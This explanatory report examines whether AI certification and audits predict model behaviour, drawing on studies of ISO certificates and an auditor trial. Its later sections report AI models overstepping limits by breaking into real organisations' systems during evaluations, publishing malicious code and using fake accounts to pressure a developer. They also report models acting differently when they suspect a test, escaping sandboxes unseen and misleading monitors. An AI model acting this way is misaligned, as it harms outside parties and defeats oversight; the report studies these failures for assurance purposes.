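AI suits type testing better than implants do in one respect, because every copy of a model file is identical, whereas every implant contains a new batch of gel. A notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, and an authority could later check that the company is running the same file. This check would immediately expose a substitution like PIP's, provided that the authority can see the file. When customers use a model over the internet, they can't tell which version produced an answer, so a provider could have a large model tested and then serve a cheaper one. Just as it might buy a mask in a shop to test it, an authority could open an ordinary customer account, submit the applications used in the original test, and see whether the rankings match.

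Type testing also assumes that the tester knows what the product is for, such as filtering air in the case of a mask. The hiring model ranks applicants, which is narrow enough to test, but the work grows quickly. Comparing two age groups takes nearly 6,000 applicants if the model treats both groups equally. If employers use the software for 20 kinds of job in 10 languages, and performance could differ in each combination, a full test needs about 200 × 6,000, or 1.2 million, applications. A general-purpose model also writes code, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, and nobody can list all its uses.

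The AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring assessment of the system built for a particular use. If the hiring company builds its product on another firm's language model, it is the provider of the high-risk system and must show that the whole system works for ranking applicants. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants can also become the provider, with all the duties of one. This is sensible, because only the company that chooses the use can test for it. But that company often cannot see the data or methods behind the underlying model and must rely on what the supplier tells it.

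The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter and does not require approval before their release. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested standards for these models as of October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

An AI system can also change more after approval than a mask can, because its provider can replace the model overnight. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The draft of EN 18286 adapts the Act's definition, which covers a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The hiring company could therefore state in advance that it will retrain the model every month on new applications, with the same design and a minimum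 ratio of 0.90, and then do so without a new assessment. It would probably need a new assessment if it replaced the underlying language model with one from another supplier.

A provider that describes only narrow changes in its plans will have to repeat the assessment often, but if it gives itself wide latitude, a buyer may soon learn little from the original approval about the version in use. Under internal control, the provider also decides whether a change is substantial, at least until an authority asks. A buyer can reduce this problem with a contract that requires notice of every model change and test results for the new version.

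Recall also works differently. A provider can switch off a hosted model for all its customers within minutes, which no maker of implants can do, but it can't retrieve copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Switching off the hiring model would not help the applicants it has already ranked too low, unless employers kept the rankings and were willing to reconsider those applications.

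## Whether certification goes with better results

A buyer choosing between two suppliers of hiring software, only one of them certified to ISO/IEC 42001, would want to know whether the certified supplier's models are likely to treat applicants better. The longest record of how certified companies perform comes from older management-system standards, which also combine written procedures, internal audits and outside certification. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001, covered safety at work. Researchers have compared companies with and without these certificates on injuries, pollution, profits and business survival.

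### Better-run companies may seek certificates

Certified companies can have better results even if certification changes nothing, because of what researchers call selection. A company with few accidents and tidy records will find an audit cheap and easy to pass, so it is more likely to apply for one.

Even if certified companies do better only because well-run companies are more likely to seek certification, a buyer can still use the certificate to pick a safer supplier. But a regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification itself improves companies, because if it doesn't, requiring it won't make badly run companies any better.

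Researchers try to separate selection from the effect of certification in two main ways. In matching, they pair each certified company with an uncertified one that looked similar beforehand. One version, propensity score matching, uses features such as industry and size to estimate how likely each company was to seek a certificate, and researchers then pair companies with similar estimates. In difference-in-differences, they take the change at certified companies and subtract the change at uncertified companies over the same years.

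These invented figures show why both are useful:

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that became certified | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Matched sites that did not | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All uncertified sites | 6.0 | 5.4 |

After certification, the certified sites have a third fewer injuries than all uncertified sites, but they already had 17% fewer before they applied. Comparing them with the matched sites gives the better estimate of certification's effect, which is 20% fewer injuries (3.6 instead of 4.5).

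Neither method can adjust for a factor that nobody recorded. If a site hires a good safety manager who both reduces injuries and applies for a certificate, the estimated effect of certification will wrongly include the reduction due to the manager.

### Injuries, profits and survival

The most encouraging evidence is about injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. American workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer cases of injury and illness than comparable ones. Using matching and a before-and-after comparison, the study estimates that certification then reduced the number of cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

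This study measures harm to people, which is much closer to what a buyer cares about than whether the paperwork is in order. Its main weakness is that employers record the injuries themselves. The true effect would be larger than 20% if certification led sites to record injuries they used to miss, and smaller if it gave managers a target that discouraged workers from reporting injuries.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers with that certificate. After certification, safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability were all better than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The gains were larger at companies with complex, tightly coupled production, where a fault in one step quickly affects the next.

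Most of the evidence on quality certificates is about how the certified companies themselves fare. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. This matters to a buyer who needs a supplier to last, but a company can survive for decades with a product that harms people outside it. The difference in survival also complicates other comparisons, because if more of the weak companies in the uncertified group close, the remaining ones are stronger on average and the two groups no longer match.

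The choice of comparison group can also change the result. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* matched certified companies with others in the same industry by size, by return on assets, or by both. Financial performance improved significantly after certification, but when it improved and by how much depended on the matching. Three years after certification, the improvement was significant whichever group was used. A study that reports only one comparison group deserves less trust, because the reader can't tell whether the result would hold with another.

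### Pollution and the law

The effect of certification on pollution is harder to determine. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. Their outcome measure was the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance with clean-air rules.

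In Potoski and Prakash's sample, certified facilities were out of compliance about 11.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 12.5% for uncertified ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall average of 11.4%, because 96% of the sample was uncertified and the average should therefore be close to 12.5%. After adjusting for which facilities sought certificates, Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about one to 14 points.

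The adjustment uses two models. The first estimates how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, based on its compliance record in 1995 and 1996, its inspections, its emissions and other features. The second estimates the effect of certification on later compliance, allowing for unrecorded factors that influence both.

Facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time were more likely to seek certification (a predicted 1.8%) than those that had always or never complied (about 1%). Facilities with more inspections were also more likely to seek it. This seems to be the opposite of the usual worry, which is that better performers seek certification. If companies with problems to fix are the ones that apply, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified facilities will hide much of the benefit.

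This is plausible, but it means that most of the estimated effect comes from the model. The model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities. But a facility with high emissions may have more equipment that can break down and put it in breach. They got similar results without this assumption, but the model then relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the unrecorded factors. The timing is also imprecise, because a facility certified late in 2001 counts as certified even though most of its compliance record is from before the certificate.

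A companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, compared emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their pollution more than those without. Potoski and Prakash cite earlier research in which Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, did not appear to reduce members' emissions, although it also required them to run an environmental management system.

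Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons why ISO 14001 might work. A management system helps companies that break rules out of ignorance, because it makes them look for the causes of their violations. An outside audit deters companies from deliberately cutting corners. They have no direct evidence for either explanation, although the regulators and plant managers they interviewed often mentioned the outside audit.

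Every facility in the ISO 14001 study was already subject to the Clean Air Act, and government inspectors could penalise it whether or not it had a certificate. The study therefore doesn't show that ISO 14001 would work if the law were weaker. AI suppliers often face much less legal pressure. In the EU, for instance, the rules for high-risk AI don't apply to hiring software until December 2027. A certificate that helps companies obey a clear law may help less where the law is unclear or hardly enforced.

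### Certificates without the work behind them

The average effect of certification can hide a large difference between companies that follow the standard closely and those that don't. Aravind and Christmann (2011) argue in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* that some companies want a certificate mainly to look legitimate, and don't follow the standard closely enough to get the intended results. They found support for this in ISO 14001 facilities, where environmental performance depended on how well a facility had put the standard into practice.

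Suppose certification reduces injuries by 40% at companies that really follow the standard and has no effect at the others. If the two groups are the same size and started with the same number of injuries, a study of all certified companies will find a 20% reduction, even though no company in it had that result. A buyer who relies on the average will underestimate the reduction at suppliers that follow the standard and overestimate it at the others.

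The two kinds of company can be hard to tell apart from their documents. The hiring-software company will have a file of test results if its staff use the age comparison to decide whether to release a model, but also if they run it after the decision because the auditor expects a file. A buyer can ask for an example of what the company did when a result was bad. If it delayed a release, changed a model or argued about a threshold, the procedure has affected its decisions.

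### The Gujarat experiment

Randomised trials avoid the problem of selection by assigning participants to groups by chance, which studies that compare companies with and without certificates can't entirely do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial tested a change in how auditors work and get paid, not the effect of having an audit at all, but it is the strongest evidence here on whether an auditor's incentives affect results.

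Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Like the impartiality rules for certification bodies, the scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost an estimated $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

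#### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
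3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

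#### What happened to the reports

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants fell in that band.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, compared with 56% in the backchecks. This gap of 29 percentage points reflects false reporting, and the new rules reduced it by 23 points, or about 80%.

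Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for AI audits because most of the rules on auditors there concern training and experience, and an auditor who knows how to take a reading may still report a false one if the client can choose another auditor next year.

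#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by less, and the change was not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The fall in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants, most of which stayed above the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The average reduction also depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those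 readings were genuine.

The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, they would keep hiring one known for leniency even if a few backchecks found errors in its reports.

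The Gujarat trial met two conditions that most AI audits do not. First, the auditors measured something with a legal limit, and a second person with the same equipment could repeat the measurement. Second, the regulator received the reports and could act on them. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had lost their electricity or water connection at least once. An ISO/IEC 42001 report goes to the client and stays confidential, so more honest auditors might produce more accurate reports without putting the same pressure on companies to improve.

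The backcheck is the easiest part to copy. A certification body could have an independent tester rerun the age comparison for one in five of the releases its auditors examined and compare the results with the client's records. It could do this without changing how AI auditors are paid.

### Auditors differ in what they find

Even without dishonesty, the number of problems in an audit report depends on who did the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, when their team had less experience or training, when the team was all male, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

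These auditors were not randomly assigned to factories, so some of the differences in results may reflect differences between the factories they visited. A factory with a returning auditor may have fixed its problems after the first visit. But the finding on payment is consistent with the Gujarat trial, and the finding on experience matters for AI audits as long as team leaders can qualify through information-security audits.

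A clean report from one auditor can be much weaker evidence than a clean report from another. Suppose a company has four serious problems, and each auditor has an independent chance of finding each one. An auditor who finds 60% of problems will miss all four about 3% of the time, compared with about 24% for an auditor who finds 30%. A buyer who sees "no nonconformities" can't tell which auditor the company had.

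Certification bodies could measure this by comparing the findings of two teams, as with penetration tests. The second team would visit the same client a few weeks after the first, without seeing the first team's findings. The client would need to hold off on repairs between the visits, or the second team would have less to find. Repeating this often would be expensive, but a few dozen such pairs would give buyers a much better idea of how far to trust a clean report.

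### Why breaches are hard to count

Information security is the closest field to AI in which companies have long held management-system certificates. The obvious test of ISO/IEC 27001 is whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, but a study can count only the breaches that companies detect and disclose. A certified company with better monitoring might appear less secure in the data because it discovers intrusions that an uncertified company would miss.

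Serious breaches are also so uncommon that measuring certification's effect on them requires a very large sample. Suppose 3% of uncertified companies disclose one each year, and certification reduces the rate by a fifth, to 2.4%. Researchers would need to follow about 11,400 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a few hundred companies, they would probably find no significant difference even if certification had prevented a fifth of the breaches, so that result would be weak evidence against the certificate.

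A better outcome to study might be one that outsiders can measure at every company, such as how many days it takes to patch a critical flaw on internet-facing servers. That covers only part of security, but it doesn't depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

### A useful study of ISO/IEC 42001

There can't yet be nearly as much direct evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 as there is on injuries. The standard appeared in December 2023, so by December 2026 a study could follow a certified organisation for at most three years, and usually much less, while the injury study covered more than two decades. If only a few hundred organisations are certified, researchers also have few to compare, spread across many industries.

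The larger obstacle is the lack of a common outcome to measure. The studies of injuries and clean-air violations used records that public agencies kept for both certified and uncertified workplaces. AI has few such records. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools come fairly close, but they don't have to cover age, and the vendor or employer arranges them. Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on what journalists notice.

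Without good outcome data, researchers could easily run an uninformative study, such as a survey asking certified companies whether their AI risk management has improved. Most would probably say yes, and some would be right, but their answers would show little about the models.

A better study would focus on one use, such as ranking job applicants, and have outsiders measure the results. Researchers could recruit software suppliers that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but don't have one. A lottery would decide which half gets help with the cost of certification now and which half gets it 18 months later. Because chance decides which suppliers get help first, selection can't explain a difference between the groups.

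An independent tester would submit the same kinds of application to each product through an ordinary customer account, before the lottery and every six months afterwards. Some applications would come in pairs that differ only in the applicant's age. The suppliers would agree to this in advance but wouldn't know the dates or the tester's accounts, and the tester wouldn't know which suppliers had been through certification. Before starting, the researchers would publish how large a gap between age groups counts as a failure.

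The study would need to be fairly large. If 40% of products fail the test without certification and 25% fail with it, researchers would need about 150 suppliers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If certification reduced failures by only a fifth, from 40% to 32%, they would need about 560 in each group, and there may not be that many willing suppliers. Measuring the size of the age gap at each supplier, before and after, would require fewer suppliers than counting passes and failures, because it uses more of the information in each test.

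Some suppliers in the first group will give up or fail the audit. The researchers should still count them in that group, since leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias. They should separately record how closely each supplier follows its own procedures, to see whether certification helps only the suppliers that follow them closely.

If enough suppliers joined, a second lottery could add backchecks, in which somebody repeats the client's tests, to half of the certification audits. Researchers could then measure what backchecks add to ordinary certification, which the Gujarat trial couldn't do because it made all its changes at once. Where a supplier certifies only one of its products, the tester could also track an uncertified one. If both improve equally, the cause may be some other change at the company, although staff may also have applied the new procedures to both products.

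## What certified processes leave unknown about model behaviour

Until researchers have measured how certified suppliers' models behave, a buyer can only reason from the process to the model. Suppose the hiring-software company holds a certificate that covers its ranking model, and the auditors found no nonconformities. To conclude that the model treats older applicants acceptably, the buyer has to assume that:

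1. the company identified the risk to older applicants;
2. its threshold, a shortlisting ratio of 0.90, is strict enough;
3. its age comparison measures that risk;
4. the result still holds when employers use the model on real applicants;
5. the model has not changed since the test.

The auditors look at how the company dealt with each of these five assumptions, but they mostly check whether staff followed the procedure. If a buyer is 90% confident in each assumption, and the assumptions are independent, the buyer can be only about 59% (0.9^5) confident that all five are true. The real figure may be higher, because a careful company will tend to get them all right, but it can't exceed the 90% confidence the buyer has in each one. If one of them is false, the model may still behave well, but the certificate is no longer a good reason to think so.

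### Risks that nobody thought to test

An auditor can check that a company has assessed its risks, that the right people approved the assessment, and that it includes the dangers a specialist would expect. But if neither the company nor the auditor has thought of a risk, the auditor will not record a nonconformity for it.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026. It regularly tests its models' hacking ability before release with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside partner, Irregular, built some of these exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that three models had broken into real organisations'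 systems, and Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs, and reached a database of customer data | As a real company that must be part of the exercise |
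| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software, which 15 real systems ran | As a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | As a simulation for most of the run, then as real, at which point it stopped |

The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

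Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. An auditor who read the release files before July could have found every required test, result and signature in place.

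When Anthropic first searched for incidents in July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs but missed the Opus 4.6 case because it had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A company's incident register can be honest but incomplete, because the company can only record the incidents it knows about.

### Whether the certificate covered these tests

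All four incidents happened while Anthropic was certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The company announced its certificate in January 2025, and its help page still listed the certificate in July 2026. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and the earliest of the other three happened that April.

It is less clear whether the exercises, which ran on an outside partner's machines, fell within the certificate's scope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the certificate as covering model development as well as products, and testing a model before release is arguably part of developing it. But neither that description nor Anthropic's announcement specifies whether the scope includes exercises on a partner's machines.

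The incidents don't show that the certification body, Schellman, missed anything. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, a month after it announced the certificate, so the initial audit can't have examined them. Later surveillance audits could have, if the evaluations were in scope, but an auditor sampling Anthropic's procedures might reasonably have picked others.

If the exercises are in scope, the next surveillance audit should look at them. Under the controls on suppliers and partners, the auditor could ask who had to confirm that the machines were offline, and whether anyone kept a record of checking. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, which suggests each side may have thought the other had checked.

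### Thresholds that the company sets and judges

A company that sets its own threshold usually also decides whether it has crossed that threshold. The hiring company can check its threshold, a ratio of 0.90, with arithmetic, but applying many AI thresholds requires judgment.

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. One danger it considers is that AI could automate so much AI research that progress outruns people's ability to control it. In its August 2026 report, the company rated this risk as low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already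 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Both changes may be justified, since early thresholds are often guesses that companies later improve. A certification auditor could check that the right managers approved a new threshold and recorded why. Judging whether the new threshold is strict enough would take specialists, and the disagreement over the research threshold suggests that even specialists with good access may not agree with the company.

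### Tests that don't measure the risk

The hiring company's age comparison may not be a valid test even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 older applicants in the test set are well qualified, but only 200 of the 1,000 younger ones are. A model that shortlists 200 from each group has a ratio of 1.0, which is above the threshold. But it leaves out at least 100 well-qualified older applicants, while the 200 places for younger applicants are enough for every well-qualified one. An auditor who recalculated the ratio would also get 1.0. The auditor would have to ask how the company chose the test applicants and who decided which were qualified to find the fault.

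Tests can be too easy to measure the limits of very capable models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit from these tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the tests no longer distinguish between them. A company can run saturated tests before every release and keep excellent records of them, even though the results no longer show which models are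 more capable.

Researchers can also misread the evidence. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend). Its main reason was that the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, but this had little effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

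A model's account of its own reasons deserves at least as much caution as a manager's word that a control works.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a valid test may not predict how a model behaves in use. The fictional companies in a test may look too tidy, or a batch of job applications that differ only in the applicant's age may look unlike anything an employer would send. A language model can detect such signs of a test and behave differently as a result.

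In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases and finds no misbehaviour. The tester can normally be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of those cases, only 40 were free of that suspicion, and from those the tester can conclude only that the rate is below about 7%.

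This reading is pessimistic, because a model may mention that it could be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. But the 40 remaining cases may not be reliable either, since models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings, reports that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

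Models may behave better when they know they are being evaluated, and this has already made it harder to tell whether newer models are safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task in nine of 43 runs of a test at UK AISI and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

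Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident has the same weakness. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The improvement may well be real, but this experiment doesn't show how often the newer models would take such an action on the real internet.

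### When monitoring is the control

If tests can't settle how a model behaves in use, a company can monitor it after deployment. Many developers have a second AI model read the first one's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and block anything it judges dangerous. A certification auditor can check that such a monitor was running and that staff followed up on its alerts, but it is much harder to check what the monitor missed.

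*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind the institute's December report, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one experiment, they told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

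Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The tested version also had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, so the figures are not a forecast for ordinary use. They do show that a company could run the same monitor every day, as its procedure requires, and catch a smaller share of escapes after changing models.

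A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors of this kind on the July incidents, they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. However, Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

An auditor can ask for a test of the monthly check. The hiring company could insert ten rankings with a known age bias into a month's data and see how many the check finds. If it finds only three, a year without alerts is weak evidence that the rankings were free of age bias.

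### Models and safeguards that change after the test

Anthropic's August report covers the models the company had on 15 July. METR published its first review of the report on 20 October, 97 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5 and tested Mythos 5.1. The review was still a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but readers would have needed further evidence about the newest models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale.

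The safeguards around a model can also fail while the model stays the same. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. After the disclosure, it raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". A gap that long could begin just after one surveillance audit and end just before the next. Even during an audit, an auditor could not tell from a record of passed tests that the classifier wasn't covering some of the traffic.

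The hiring company's customers might start using its model for warehouse jobs after the company tested it on office jobs. The model would be unchanged and every release record would still be accurate, but the age comparison would no longer describe the applicants the model ranks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

A reviewer can also examine the claim about risk directly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

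Anthropic's report sets out its argument as a chain of claims, which helps readers challenge each one. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no new tests, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and say their conclusions did not change.

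METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

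This review is much more useful than a certificate to anyone worried about misalignment, even though the reviewers saw less of the company than certification auditors usually do. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have read the same report and found that Anthropic had identified the risk, assessed it, and had managers approve the result. Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether the conclusion was right and published their doubts. Their agreement depends on the models' limited capabilities, so it will probably stop holding as models improve. In June, METR's hardest tasks had already failed to show the limits of Mythos 5.

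### Cruise and the gap between conformity and assurance

Investigators published a great deal about one case of physical harm involving a robotaxi. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then made a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) derived 159 audit questions from ISO/IEC 42001 and went back over the public record to answer them. They could answer only 51, recording a nonconformity for 50 and conformity for one.

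That result is weak evidence about how Cruise was run. Investigators write about what went wrong and rarely mention procedures that worked, so the questions that could be answered from their reports were mostly about failures. Surve and colleagues also knew the outcome. They don't treat Cruise as a company that conformed to the standard, which was published two months after the crash. The case therefore can't show that a certified company would have avoided the crash, or that an audit would have missed the danger.

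In one incident, a self-driving car did not keep track of a pedestrian's position, its control software chose to move when the car should have stayed still, and remote staff couldn't intervene before the movement finished. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated about and reported the incident. An auditor might record "inadequate operational control" for several of these failures, but they would need quite different repairs. Surve and colleagues therefore label each finding with the part of the system it concerns and how mature the practice is.

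In a trial of the method, an invented robot company called Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%. Each practice was then scored from 0 to 4 on monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as high assurance. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, or 34.3%, reached that level. With other reasonable cut-offs, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

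These percentages describe Meridian, a company the researchers invented, so they don't measure how many certified companies have weak controls. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, which it would have had to fix before it could be certified. But its weaknesses are realistic. It didn't monitor how well its models performed in use, and its management system excluded the network that carried stop commands to the robots. Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned governance and only 32 concerned a technical part of the robots or the people supervising them, so an average across all the questions would be a poor measure of whether a robot stops in time.

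### What a process audit catches that a test misses

Management systems still matter to buyers despite these cases, because a behavioural evaluation is also only a sample. In the institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If each run independently had that chance, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's behavioural evaluations before release gave no warning.

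Many of the harms also began with people's decisions, which an auditor can examine. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the exercises and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had said which systems were off limits. None of these measures requires insight into how a model works, and a competent auditor could check all of them.

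The UK institute responded to its own incident in the same way. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of the work at the end of September. These changes will limit the damage from any model it tests next, whether or not the model suspects a test.

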